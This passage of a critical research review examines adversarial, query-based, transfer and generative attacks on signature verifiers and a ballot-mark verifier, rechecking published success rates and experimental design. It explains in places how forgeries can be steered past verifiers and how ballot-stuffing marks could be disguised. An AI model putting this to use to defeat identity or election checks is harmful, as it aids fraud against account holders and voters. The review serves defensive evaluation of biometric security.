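where Fᵢₖ is the strength of pattern i at position k. Suppose one map responds to steep strokes and another to thick ink. Their G is large if the steep strokes tend to be thick, wherever on the page they are. The full table of these numbers describes the texture of the writing but not its layout. The penalty is the squared difference between the forgery's table and the genuine signature's table, summed over all entries.

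Guo and colleagues treat a forgery and a genuine signature as the same content in two slightly different styles, and this part of the penalty is meant to reduce the difference in style. It raised the attack's success rate by 7 percentage points on CEDAR and 18 on the Bengali set. But the maps come from the network under attack, which also calculates its embedding from them. Matching the maps may help for that reason alone, even if they capture nothing a person would call handwriting style.

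The last part penalizes roughness. It sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so an isolated speck that differs from the paper by h adds 4h² to the penalty, h² for each of its four neighbours. A smooth smudge adds less. In tests on 50 samples from each dataset, this part had little effect on the success rate but helped reduce the amount of change.

### Was the comparison fair?

All the standard attacks except Carlini-Wagner could change each pixel by no more than a fixed limit, either 5% or 30% of the brightness range. The new attack had no such limit, only a penalty for making changes. Guo and colleagues measured the average size of its changes in the small tests of 50 samples but give no matching figures for the standard attacks, so it is unclear whether the new attack succeeded with smaller or larger changes than they did.

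The limits probably don't explain the 0%, though. They are about 13 and 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average RMSE of only 3 to 7 to get forgeries past Hafemann's SigNet. The limits may even have been too high for the one-step attack, since its usual version changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, even on blank paper, and can easily overshoot.

Guo and colleagues blame the plain background. In their view, added noise can make small details of a forgery match the reference, but it also misleads the network about the overall scale of the signature. They argue that their attack avoids this by correcting details without disturbing the strokes.

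They tested part of this explanation by allowing PGD to change only the ink. The attack still got no forgeries accepted, so noise on the blank paper can't be the whole problem. They take the result as support for their point about scale, but they never measured how the network responds to it. Hafemann's test images also had blank backgrounds, and Carlini-Wagner got nearly all of those forgeries accepted.

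A simpler explanation is that the standard attacks were badly set up. On CEDAR, the one-step attack with the 5% limit got every genuine signature rejected. With the same limit, PGD succeeded with one pair in 1,380 and MIM with none. An attack that takes many steps and adjusts its direction as it goes should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, especially at the easier task of getting genuine signatures rejected. On the Bengali set, PGD confined to the ink got 72.60% of genuine signatures rejected with the 5% limit but only 20.34% with the 30% limit, although the looser limit allows every change that the tighter one does.

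The choice of loss may be part of why the standard attacks had trouble. Guo and colleagues had them all increase the network's own contrastive loss, which is flat for a forged pair more than 1 apart, so an attack on such a pair has no slope to follow. The first part of the new attack's penalty has a slope at every distance above the threshold. The paper doesn't report the distances, so the number of pairs affected is unknown.

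It is also suspicious that the verifier accepted none of the 9,433 Bengali forgeries under any of the standard attacks. If it accepted about a third of the forgeries without any attack, many of the rejected ones were probably close to the threshold, and a small change in the right direction should have gotten some of them accepted. With the style penalty added to PGD, the verifier accepted at most 2.01%.

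### Why did Carlini-Wagner get 0% here and almost 100% there?

The two experiments with Carlini-Wagner differed in several ways:

| | Hafemann's SigNet | Dey's SigNet |
|---|---|---|
| What the network learned | To name the writer, from genuine signatures | To compare pairs, some with forgeries |
| When the verifier accepts | The image is on the right side of a boundary for that person | The image is within about 0.03 of one reference |
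| Balance between small changes and acceptance | The attack searched for it | The researchers fixed it in advance |
| Forgeries accepted | 95% to 100% | 0% |

Dey's network may be the harder target because its training included skilled forgeries. A forgery that starts at a distance of 1 from a reference has to close 97% of that distance to get within 0.03. How far it has to move depends heavily on the threshold. *Signature Forgery Detection* (2025) describes another verifier trained with contrastive loss and a margin of 1, but it accepts any pair closer than 0.5, so the same forgery would have to move only about half as far.

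A small target can make an attack harder, but the new attack hit it in 92% of the CEDAR pairs even without style transfer. That version closely resembles Carlini-Wagner. Both start with the forgery, use gradients to look for an image that the verifier accepts, and penalize the size of the change. Carlini-Wagner's 0% on the same pairs is therefore probably due to how the researchers adapted and tuned it.

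The attack's settings support this. Guo and colleagues fixed c, a weight that the Carlini-Wagner attack normally searches for, and stopped after 50 steps. The paper's text lists the values of c as 0 and 1, but its results table lists 0 and 0.1. In the original formula, setting c to 0 removes any reason to change the image. Yet this setting still caused 58% of the genuine Bengali signatures to be rejected, so c must have had some other role in their version. They also replaced the setting that controls how far past the decision boundary an image should go.

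The 0% is therefore weak evidence that Dey's network resists the Carlini-Wagner attack. Running the attack, with its usual search for c, on both networks with the same signatures would settle how much the network matters, but neither study did this.

### What the attacker needs

The new attack steers a forgery towards one particular genuine signature, which in the experiment was the same image the verifier used as its reference. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may not have a clear, high-quality example of the target's signature.

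An attacker who had the reference image could submit a copy of it, which would be at distance 0. The new attack has an advantage only if the bank checks for duplicates or the attacker has to start from a forgery for some other reason.

The attacker more likely has a different signature by the same person, for example from a letter. The study doesn't test this case, and the tight threshold could make the attack much harder. Suppose the attack stops when the forgery is 0.03 from the attacker's copy, and that copy is 0.02 from the bank's reference. The forgery could then be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 from the reference, but the verifier accepts it only up to 0.03. Bringing the forgery's distance from the attacker's copy well below the threshold would help, but the first part of the penalty switches off as soon as the forgery reaches the threshold.

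### Altering both images

Guo's attack has to search again for every pair. *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network, called a generator, in advance to produce the changes. Once trained, the generator alters an image in a single pass. The attack changes both images in a pair, so the verifier has no unaltered reference to compare against.

The main target was MarkMatch, a verifier that judges whether two pen marks on ballots come from the same hand. Its purpose is to detect ballot stuffing, in which one person fills in several ballots. MarkMatch turns each mark into an embedding of 64 numbers and calculates the score

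ℓ = cos(z₁, z₂) / 0.07

where z₁ and z₂ are the two embeddings. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a higher score means more similar marks.

The generator learns to lower the scores of same-hand pairs and raise those of different-hand pairs. The main part of its training loss is the average of

α · (ℓ after − ℓ before)

with α = 1 for a same-hand pair and α = −1 for a different-hand pair. A same-hand score that falls from 10 to 4 contributes −6, and a different-hand score that rises from 1 to 4 contributes −3. Both lower the loss. The calculation requires gradients from the verifier, so this is a white-box attack, even though the authors call the final stage black-box because the trained generator no longer needs access.

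The attack cut MarkMatch's accuracy from 95.4% to 38.6% on 394 test pairs, about half of which paired samples from the same hand. Diff-PGD, which searches for a new change each time, reduced accuracy to 66.0%. Two attacks without access to the network did less damage. Accuracy fell to 73.6% after an attack developed on a substitute network and to 91.9% after one that relied on repeated queries.

Most of the damage was to same-hand pairs, whose average score fell from 9.99 to −2.48. The average for different-hand pairs rose from 0.64 to 3.34, still below the threshold of about 5.6 above which MarkMatch accepts a pair as the work of one hand. Here too, false rejections were easier to cause than false acceptances.

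Zhao and colleagues report accuracy but no false acceptance rate. Part of it can be worked out. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, accuracy is the average of the share of same-hand pairs accepted, t, and the share of different-hand pairs rejected. An accuracy of 0.386 therefore means

false acceptance rate = 1 − 2 × 0.386 + t = 0.228 + t

The rate was thus at least 23%. It was at most about 56%, because the verifier outputs probabilities, and their average for same-hand pairs after the attack was too low for more than a third of those pairs to have passed.

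The same calculation gives a minimum for the signature networks, assuming their test pairs were also balanced. SigScatNet is another Siamese network for signatures, and the DenseNet verifier uses the same kind of image network as MarkMatch.

| Verifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lowest possible false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkMatch (ballot marks) | 95.4% | 38.6% | 23% |
| SigScatNet | 98.2% | 32.4% | 35% |
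| DenseNet verifier for CEDAR | 97.0% | 50.1% | 0% |
| Dey's SigNet | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |

Dey's SigNet would score 50% accuracy if it accepted every pair of signatures, genuine or forged, or if it rejected every pair. Only the first would help a forger, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two cases. Only the SigScatNet result shows that a substantial share of altered forgeries passed as genuine.

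The signature results may also overstate the generator's effect on a new person's signature, because it may have already seen the test images in training. Zhao and colleagues split each verifier's test pairs at random, using 80% to train the generator and 20% to test it. If they kept Dey's division of CEDAR, all those pairs came from the same five writers and 240 images. Each image appears in many pairs, so nearly every test image would also have been in the generator's training data, paired with a different image. The generator processes one image at a time, so it could have learned a suitable change for each.

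### When could an attacker alter the reference too?

A bank normally compares a questioned signature with a reference that the attacker can't alter, but Zhao and colleagues tested only pairs in which both images had been altered. The attack would probably be weaker with a clean reference, because it could shift only one of the two embeddings. The generator also doesn't take the reference as input, so it has little information about where to move a forgery's embedding beyond what it can extract from the name and the forger's imitation.

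An insider with access to the stored references could alter both images. Hafemann and colleagues also describe how an outsider could exploit a verifier that adds newly accepted signatures to its references. The attacker could submit altered images of the target's genuine signature, which would look normal to staff, and wait for the system to store them. The altered references could later help someone else's signature pass. The researchers didn't test this attack, which requires genuine signatures by the target and a way to submit them as digital images.

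The attack is better suited to ballot marks. A check for whether one person marked several ballots has no trusted reference, and a person who did so made all the marks being compared. That person wants the marks to look as if different people made them, which is also the effect the generator is best at producing. But a pen can't reproduce calculated changes to pixels, so the attacker would have to print them on the ballots or alter the scans.

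Zhao and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible to human observers, but they didn't show the images to any test subjects. They rely on two numerical limits. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the total change to an image (the L2 distance) could not exceed 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ballot-mark image has 51 × 51 × 3 = 7,803 values, so the second limit allows an RMSE of up to

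255 × 2.5 / √7,803 ≈ 7.2

This is slightly more than the average needed to get random forgeries past Hafemann's SigNet, and Hafemann and colleagues could see the noise in some of their images. When Zhao and colleagues effectively removed the limit on total change, they saw stronger colour artefacts around the marks, but the verifier's accuracy fell only from 38.6% to 37.8%.

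## Can an attacker succeed without knowing the network?

An attacker who doesn't know the network can query the real verifier and learn from its answers, or build a substitute network, attack that, and hope the altered image transfers to the real one. Both approaches can get genuine signatures rejected, but there is little evidence that they get forgeries accepted. In 2019, Hafemann and colleagues tried both against their own SigNet and got no random forgeries and at most 3.5% of skilled ones accepted. Two later attacks seem far more successful, but neither paper's abstract specifies whether success meant a forgery accepted or a genuine signature rejected. *Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a success rate of 92.1%, and *DR-SigAttack*, a 2025 preprint, describes strong transfer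 between networks.

### Learning from the verifier's answers

Some verifiers return a score, and others return only a verdict. With a score s, an attacker can estimate the slopes that a white-box attacker would calculate. The slope for pixel i is approximately

(s(X + h·eᵢ) − s(X − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where X is the image, h is a small change in brightness, and eᵢ means that only pixel i changes. This takes two queries per pixel, or 66,000 for the 33,000-pixel images in the 2019 study, and the slopes change as soon as the image does.

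A cheaper method changes all the pixels at once in a random pattern u, records the effect on the score, and averages over many patterns:

g = average of (s(X + σu) − s(X)) · u / σ

where σ sets the strength of the pattern. Patterns that raise the score count positively and those that lower it count negatively, so the average g points roughly in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Hafemann and colleagues cite work on object recognition in which random patterns needed 10 to 100 times fewer evaluations than an earlier estimation method, but they didn't try either method on signatures.

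Neither simulated annealing, which needs the verifier's score, nor the decision-based attack, which needs only its decision to accept or reject, got many forgeries past SigNet. But each search stopped after at most 1,000 steps, which is not many for an image with 33,000 pixels, so a longer search might have done better.

Even 1,000 attempts would be hard to hide from a bank, since each is a signature submitted under the same customer's name. A limit on failed attempts would stop most searches of this kind. It would not help if the attacker had a working copy of the verifier, even one with unreadable weights, because the attacker could query it in private.

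An older query attack was apparently much more effective. *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-Independent Signature Verification* (Bird, 2022) mentions a hill-climbing attack from the Autonomous University of Madrid that overcame a signature verifier 95% of the time. A hill-climbing attack changes the input, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Bird doesn't give the number of queries or the type of verifier, so this result is hard to compare with those for SigNet.

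### Why change only the ink?

The query attacks of 2019 spread faint noise over the whole page, which made them easy to undo. Background cleaning picks a brightness threshold between ink and paper and resets everything lighter to blank. Before cleaning, the two query attacks made SigNet reject 97% to 100% of genuine signatures. After Hafemann and colleagues cleaned the altered images, it rejected less than 2%.

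Li and colleagues designed their attack to avoid this problem. It changes only the strokes, using a gradient-free search that repeatedly updates which pixels to alter and optimizes how strongly to alter them. They say they restricted it to the strokes mainly because a mark on blank paper is easier to see than a slight change in the darkness of a line.

Suppose ink covers 5% of a 33,000-pixel image, or 1,650 pixels. Estimating every slope separately would take 3,300 queries instead of 66,000. If the attack changed each ink pixel by 20 brightness levels, the RMSE over the whole image would be

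20 × √0.05 ≈ 4.5

This is close to the RMSE of the 2019 one-step attack, but none of the change would be on the blank paper. Ink already varies in darkness with the pen and the pressure, which may help hide a change of this size. Most of the altered pixels would also still be dark enough to survive background cleaning.

Under this restriction, the attack can't add a stroke where the forgery has none. This limitation should matter most for a random forgery, whose strokes may have little in common with the target's signature.

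Li and colleagues say background cleaning defeats almost all earlier attacks on signature verification but not theirs. The 2019 results only partly support the claim about earlier attacks. Cleaning reduced the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack with random forgeries from at least 96% to zero, but the one-step attack still got 24% to 31% of skilled forgeries accepted, compared with 34% to 41% before cleaning.

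### Two opposite accounts of the same attack

Later papers give conflicting accounts of what Li and colleagues found. According to Bird, their changes were invisible and succeeded in 92.1% of cases. *Deep Generative Attacks and Countermeasures for Data-Driven Offline Signature Verification* (2023) reports that people can detect their altered images and that the images failed to deceive verifiers.

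The abstract by Li and colleagues contradicts the second account on both points. They report a 92.1% success rate against what they call the state-of-the-art verification method, and they describe the changes as "almost invisible". The account in *Deep Generative Attacks* may come from mistaking the abstract's opening criticism of earlier attacks for the paper's own findings. There, Li and colleagues describe the earlier attacks as perceptible to human eyes and not very useful against signature verification.

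Bird's version is much closer to the abstract but still goes beyond it. Bird writes "invisible" where the abstract has "almost invisible", and describes a successful attack on signature verification as one that lets somebody pass off another person's signature. The abstract says only that the method "defeats" the verifier, which could also mean that it gets genuine signatures rejected.

The meaning of the 92.1% depends on which images the researchers attacked:

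| Images attacked | What a 92.1% success rate would mean for forgeries |
|---|---|
| Only forgeries that the verifier had rejected | If the verifier accepts 7% without an attack, about 93% get through in total |
| Equal numbers of rejected forgeries and accepted genuine signatures | The attack got at least 84.2% of the rejected forgeries accepted |
| Only genuine signatures | Nothing |

The 84.2% in the middle row assumes that the attack got every genuine signature rejected. If some were still accepted, the success rate with forgeries must have been higher, because the two rates average 92.1%.

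Li and colleagues call their 92.1% success rate surprisingly high, which suggests that they attacked at least some forgeries. The 2019 query attacks had already gotten nearly 99% or more of genuine signatures rejected, so 92.1% would not be surprising for that task alone. This is only indirect evidence, however. The stroke restriction makes every attack harder, and they may have been comparing their result with other attacks under the same restriction.

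The abstract also doesn't name the networks or datasets, or give the number of queries. An attack that needs 100 queries is a much greater practical threat than one that needs 100,000. Li and colleagues describe theirs as the first black-box attack of its kind on signature verification, but the 2019 decision-based attack also used only the verifier's decisions.

### What does "almost invisible" mean?

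Neither Li and colleagues' abstract nor the abstract of *DR-SigAttack* mentions human judges or names a measure of visual difference, although the *DR-SigAttack* abstract describes its changes as imperceptible. Researchers often use a formula to measure this difference, and the choice of formula can strongly affect how an attack on signatures scores.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, list several common measures. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for ordinary images is

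20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

in decibels. An RMSE of 1.4 gives about 45 decibels and one of 6.5 gives about 32. Higher values mean smaller changes, but the measure is only another way of writing RMSE, so it also ignores where on the page a change falls.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) does better on this point. It compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in two images, then averages the results. Identical patches score 1. For a patch of blank paper with added random noise, the usual formula reduces to about

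58.5 / (58.5 + σ²)

where σ is the typical size of the noise. Noise of 6.5 brightness levels lowers the score to about 0.58. If it covers the whole page, the average for the image will also be fairly close to 0.58.

Now suppose that an attack alters only the strokes, that one patch in ten contains ink, and that the scores of those patches fall to 0.6. The average is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

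The blank paper raises the average SSIM even though every stroke has changed considerably, so attacks that change only the ink get higher SSIM scores. That is reasonable for someone glancing at a cheque, but a document examiner studies the line itself, where the patches score 0.6.

### Why attacks on a substitute often fail

An attacker can craft an image without querying the real verifier if an attack on a substitute network transfers to it. The attacker trains the substitute on whatever signatures are available, or on the real verifier's answers to a set of signatures, and can then calculate gradients as in a white-box attack. The attacker needs to submit the finished image to the real verifier only once, so a limit on failed attempts offers little protection.

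In 2019 tests, forgeries altered to fool a substitute network hardly ever fooled the target network when the two were trained on different people's signatures. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* would call this attacker "grey-box", meaning one who knows the network's design but not its weights.

The two query methods can also run on a substitute. When the attacker had the network but not the classifier, simulated annealing got 51% to 54% of genuine signatures rejected. Without the network, it still got 49% to 51% rejected. The target network differed slightly between the two tests, but the loss was clearly small. The decision-based attack's success rate fell by more than half, from between 40% and 48% to about 19%.

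Annealing adds fairly random noise, which probably makes any network less likely to accept a genuine signature. The search stops as soon as the substitute rejects the image, so the image is only just past the substitute's boundary. Another network's boundary may be slightly nearer or farther, which would explain a transfer rate of about half. The decision-based attack goes on to remove as much noise as it can while the substitute still rejects the image, which tailors the image more closely to the substitute.

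General damage to an image can't help a forger in the same way, because a forgery has to end up resembling the target's signatures.

### Does tuning the substitute to strokes help?

*DR-SigAttack* tries to make the substitute give more weight to the features that any signature verifier needs. It adds a component called triplet attention, then fine-tunes the substitute to detect the stroke characteristics that distinguish signatures.

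Inside a network, an image becomes a stack of maps, each showing where one visual pattern occurs. Triplet attention rescales the values in these maps in three ways, based on which patterns occur in which rows, which patterns occur in which columns, and which positions matter across all the patterns. It then averages the three results. A thin upward stroke near the start of a name could therefore receive more weight than blank paper or a similar mark elsewhere.

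The attack calculates the gradient on the tuned substitute and changes the image along or against it. If the gradient is of the distance between a questioned signature and a reference, moving along it makes the two look less alike, which would suit a false-rejection attack. Moving against it makes them look more alike, which would suit a false-acceptance attack.

The "DR" stands for "distribution-relevant". The idea is presumably to move an image towards or away from the features that real signatures share, and not just across one network's decision boundary. If two verifiers both rely on the shape of a particular loop, changing the loop should affect both, whereas a pixel pattern that happens to affect one network need not affect the other.

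The experiments used GPDS Synthetic, CEDAR and BHSig260. According to the abstract, the attack keeps high success rates and strong transfer even after "various standard and advanced defense mechanisms". The abstract gives no percentages and doesn't name the defences, so readers can't tell which ones fail. Surviving background cleaning would be a much weaker result than fooling a network trained to resist altered images.

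*DR-SigAttack* may not conflict with the near-zero transfer of 2019. If it counts rejected genuine signatures as successes, strong transfer would be unsurprising, since the one-step attack had already made an unfamiliar network reject 60% to 64% of genuine signatures in 2019. Larger changes to the images could also have improved transfer.

If forgeries did transfer well, overlapping training data could matter as much as the stroke tuning, because the two 2019 networks had no writers in common.

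CEDAR's grey and white backgrounds could also make attacks seem to transfer better than they do, because two very different networks might both learn to rely on them. A change to the paper colour could then fool both networks but would fail at a bank that cleans its scans. A convincing test would use different writers for the two networks, remove CEDAR's backgrounds, and report results for forgeries and genuine signatures separately.

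The 2026 experiments by Zhao and colleagues don't settle the question either. The attack they developed on a substitute model left the ballot-mark verifier MarkMatch with an accuracy of 73.6%, but false rejections alone could account for its errors. With equal numbers of same-hand and different-hand pairs, the verifier would score 73.6% if it accepted 47.2% of the same-hand pairs and none of the different-hand pairs.

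### Are poor-quality images easier to attack?

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* states that attacks on signature verifiers succeed more often on poor-quality images, with error rates rising by about 49.19% under certain test conditions. The survey, whose first author also led the attack on Dey's SigNet by Guo and colleagues, cites the 2019 study by Hafemann and colleagues for this finding.

The preprint of that study doesn't support the claim. It has no experiment that compares good and poor images, and the figure of 49.19% doesn't appear in it. The figure also doesn't match any success rate possible with the study's 174 test images, since the nearest are 48.85% (85 successes) and 49.43% (86 successes). It could be a relative increase between two rates, but the survey doesn't identify them.

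The closest evidence in the 2019 study is a comparison between datasets. The table shows how well the SigNet verifiers did on each dataset without an attack, and how much noise the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to get a random forgery accepted. Each cell lists the linear classifier first and the curved one second.

| Dataset | Equal error rate for skilled forgeries (%) | RMSE needed for a random forgery |
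|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 12.0 / 11.8 | 3.4 / 4.1 |
| Brazilian PUC-PR | 6.8 / 5.2 | 4.6 / 5.7 |
| GPDS (160 writers) | 7.7 / 6.8 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
| MCYT-75 | 7.1 / 7.0 | 7.8 / 8.5 |

Attacks needed the least noise on CEDAR, where the verifiers made the most errors, and the second least on the Brazilian signatures, where they made the fewest. The datasets also differ in their writers, forgers and scanners, so even a consistent pattern would not have shown that image quality was the cause.

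The survey also claims that poor capture of signatures raises the false acceptance rate, citing Tasmina Islam's 2017 thesis at the University of Kent, *Increasing Reliability and Security in Handwritten Signature Biometrics*, but it gives no figures. A higher false acceptance rate would help a forger even if the attack worked no better. For example, if poor scans raised the rate from 7% to 15% and an attack succeeded with 20% of the forgeries that would otherwise be rejected, the total accepted would rise from about 26% to 32%.

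*Deep Generative Attacks* measures the quality of computer-generated signatures with SSIM, comparing each signature with the skilled forgery it was modeled on. It found that verifiers accepted the signatures more often when their SSIM was lower, with a correlation of −0.864. This is not evidence about poor scans, because a low SSIM here means that the signature looks different from the forgery, and even a perfectly sharp image can have one.

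Poor image quality could help or hinder an attacker. Grain and stains might hide an attacker's changes from a person, while blur or heavy compression might erase the changes before they reach the network. To separate these effects, researchers would have to scan the same signatures at several levels of quality, keep the verifier's threshold fixed, and attack each version.

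## Are computer-generated and robot-written signatures accepted?

In published tests, verifiers have accepted between 1% and 100% of computer-generated signatures, and about a quarter to a third of signatures that plotters wrote on paper. Unlike adversarial perturbations, which alter an existing image, generators and plotters make a new one, usually without any information about the verifier. Few of these tests, however, show that a machine can forge a particular person's signature. One verifier was given no information about whose signature it was checking, and others accepted random black and white dots more often than generated signatures.

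### How a network produces a signature

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposite goals. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label y, which determines the kind of image the generator should produce. Training looks for

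min over G, max over D of E[log D(x | y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | y)))]

where x is a real image, G is the generator, D is the discriminator and E means an average. Suppose the discriminator gives a real signature a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.5, the sum falls to about −0.80. Training the discriminator pushes it back up.

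The label limits what the attack can achieve. If it only distinguishes "genuine" from "forged", the generator learns to draw signatures that look genuine but don't imitate any particular person's. To imitate one person's signature, the generator needs a label or an example that identifies that person.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) works by compression. Its encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. The encoder gives each number a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The training loss is

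L = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the image badly. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the encoder's range q differs from a standard bell curve p. For a single number with mean m and a spread of 1, it equals m²/2. Penalizing this difference keeps the codes for all the training images close together around zero, so a new code from the same region usually decodes to a similar image. A VAE can produce variations on a signature by encoding it and decoding several random draws from the resulting range.

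### Robots with pens

Bird tested both computer-generated and robot-written signatures in a 2022 preprint, which a journal published in revised form in 2023. Two consumer plotters, the Line-us and the iDraw 2.0, each drew ink copies of the same 25 genuine signatures from CEDAR. Bird scanned the copies and ran them through a neural network trained to separate CEDAR's genuine signatures from its forgeries. The network accepted 6 of the 25 Line-us copies and 8 of the 25 iDraw copies. It also accepted 297 of 1,000 images from a conditional GAN.

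Bird compares these results with the network's accuracy of 87.12%, an error rate of about 13%. That rate combines errors on genuine signatures with errors on forgeries, so the better baseline is the share of human forgeries that the network accepted. Bird doesn't report this share, but it can be calculated from two other figures in the paper.

The test set was a fifth of CEDAR's 2,640 images, or 528, presumably half of them genuine. A recall of 0.894 means that the network accepted 236 of the 264 genuine signatures. A precision of 0.855 means that genuine signatures made up 85.5% of everything it accepted, so it accepted 276 images in total. The other 40 were forgeries, and

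40 / 264 ≈ 15%

These numbers also match the accuracy exactly, since 236 accepted genuine signatures and 224 rejected forgeries make 460 correct answers out of 528. If Bird calculated precision and recall for forgeries instead, the network accepted 28 of them, or 11%. Another version of the network with the same accuracy accepted only about 6% of forgeries but rejected 19% of genuine signatures.

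The table adds a 95% interval to each result, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the data.

| Images | Accepted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signatures | 236 of 264 | 89% | 85% to 93% |
| Human forgeries | 40 of 264 | 15% | 11% to 20% |
| Line-us copies | 6 of 25 | 24% | 11% to 43% |
| iDraw copies | 8 of 25 | 32% | 17% to 52% |
| GAN images | 297 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

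The Line-us copies may have passed no more often than human forgeries. If their true acceptance rate were 15%, a test of 25 copies would produce six or more acceptances about 17% of the time. At the same rate, eight or more acceptances, as the iDraw achieved, would occur about 3% of the time, so there is some evidence that its copies passed more often than human forgeries. A larger test could easily change either result.

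The plotters were also copying genuine signatures, and the network accepted 89% of the originals. Copying evidently removed most of what made them acceptable. Bird noticed that the robots smoothed out small squiggles and that the iDraw's line crossings looked different from the original's. A different pen or scanner may also have changed the thickness of the lines, and that difference would remain after Bird converted every pixel to pure black or white. The low acceptance rates may therefore be due more to line quality than to the signature's shape.

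### A verifier that doesn't know the name

Bird's network received one image at a time and labelled it genuine or forged. The paper doesn't mention giving the network a reference signature or a claimed identity, so it could learn only traits that separate CEDAR's forgeries from its genuine signatures in general, such as a hesitant line.

Such a network cannot detect random forgeries. If someone submits Alice's ordinary signature under Bob's name, the network would presumably accept it about 89% of the time, because it is still a genuine signature. Bird calls the system writer-independent, but unlike writer-independent verifiers such as Dey's SigNet, it does not compare the questioned signature with a reference. The plotter results therefore do not measure how often a robot could pass as a given customer.

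The GAN results have even less to do with impersonation, because the label specified only whether the generator should produce a "real" or a "forged" signature, not whose. Some of the images contained a recognizable letter, but Bird describes the output overall as "generalised clouds of pixels". The network accepted the GAN images about twice as often as human forgeries. Retraining it on robot and GAN examples lowered the acceptance rates to between 4% and 12%.

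### Random dots did better than generated signatures

In the 2024 version of *Deep Generative Attacks*, Ngo, Kumar and Cao tested verifiers that were given a claimed identity. Three standard image networks, DenseNet201, ResNet152V2 and Xception, supplied the features. Each customer had a separate classifier, trained on two thirds of that person's genuine signatures and two thirds of the skilled forgeries of them. Training on forgeries favors the verifier, since a bank rarely has forgeries of a new customer's signature.

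The attack also started from skilled forgeries. For each one, a conditional GAN and a VAE produced nine new images. The researchers also made 5,000 images in which every pixel was black or white at random. They call this a "random attack", which is different from random forgeries, which are real signatures by other people.

The table shows the percentage of images accepted. Each cell lists DenseNet201, ResNet152V2 and Xception in that order.

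| Dataset | Human forgeries | VAE images | GAN images | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BHSig260 Bengali | 0.00 / 0.80 / 0.50 | 1.12 / 2.20 / 2.16 | 24.72 / 32.31 / 39.32 | 46.94 / 61.64 / 41.52 |
| CEDAR | 1.36 / 5.68 / 3.41 | 19.12 / 23.84 / 24.75 | 32.27 / 35.53 / 37.17 | 30.50 / 55.58 / 52.30 |
| BHSig260 Hindi | 1.81 / 3.04 / 3.75 | 2.33 / 4.25 / 4.29 | 21.29 / 22.08 / 21.05 | 46.90 / 44.62 / 32.22 |

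These values come from the paper's chart of attack results. The paper's text gives different figures for human forgeries of the Hindi signatures, but those are the CEDAR figures repeated by mistake.

The verifiers accepted random dots more often than GAN images in eight of the nine comparisons, with average rates of 46% and 30%, but one of the paper's captions says that the GAN caused the highest false acceptance rates. The abstract says that synthetic signatures raised the rates to between 19.12% and 61.64%, but the upper figure is for random dots, and the range leaves out the six VAE results below 5%.

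Those six results show what happened when the generator copied well. On the Bengali and Hindi sets, the VAE images closely resembled the forgeries they came from. The verifiers accepted them only slightly more often than human forgeries, because a copy of a forgery that the verifier would reject is mostly rejected too.

The 46% average for random dots probably reflects differences between customers' classifiers rather than a 46% chance on each attempt. A network that summarizes patterns over the whole image produces similar output for any page of random dots, so each customer's classifier probably accepted either nearly all of them or almost none. On the Bengali set, DenseNet201's 46.94% would then mean that the classifiers of about 47 of the 100 customers accepted almost any page of dots and the rest almost none. An attacker would therefore gain little from repeated attempts against the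 same customer.

### Why did less similar images pass more often?

Ngo and colleagues calculated SSIM, the measure of structural similarity, between each generated image and the forgery it came from. For two patches x and y in the same position, it is the product of three parts:

brightness: l = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

structure: s = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

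Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ is the standard deviation of its pixel values, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is positive when the two patches tend to be light and dark in the same places. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. Unrelated patches score about 0, and patches with opposite patterns can score below 0.

SSIM depends heavily on position. Suppose a stroke covers 10% of a patch in both images. If the two strokes coincide, the patch scores 1. If one stroke keeps its shape but shifts sideways until the two no longer overlap, brightness and contrast still match, but the covariance drops from 0.09 to −0.01 (counting ink as 1 and paper as 0), and the score falls to about −0.1. Two genuine signatures by one person can therefore have a low SSIM because their strokes don't line up exactly.

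The VAE images had an average SSIM of 0.94 on both the Bengali and Hindi sets and 0.51 on CEDAR. The GAN images averaged between 0.10 and 0.13. False acceptance tended to be higher when SSIM was lower, with a correlation of −0.864.

The correlation is less precise than it looks. The published p-value matches a calculation from 27 data points, probably one for each combination of the three networks, the three datasets and three sets of generated images. The third set came from a VAE that the researchers tuned to produce an SSIM of about 0.05. But SSIM was averaged over each set of images, so the 27 points would have only nine different SSIM values. Much of the correlation reflects the contrast between near copies of forgeries, which the verifiers usually rejected, and images that barely resembled the forgeries. Among the GAN images, SSIM hardly varied, yet acceptance ranged from 21% to 39%.

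Ngo and colleagues explain the result by the verifier having two classes, so that an image far from the forgeries is "in turn, closer to genuine signatures". That may describe which side of the decision boundary the image falls on, but the image need not look like a genuine signature. SSIM measured only the distance from a forgery, and the random dots, which don't resemble anyone's signature, passed even more often.

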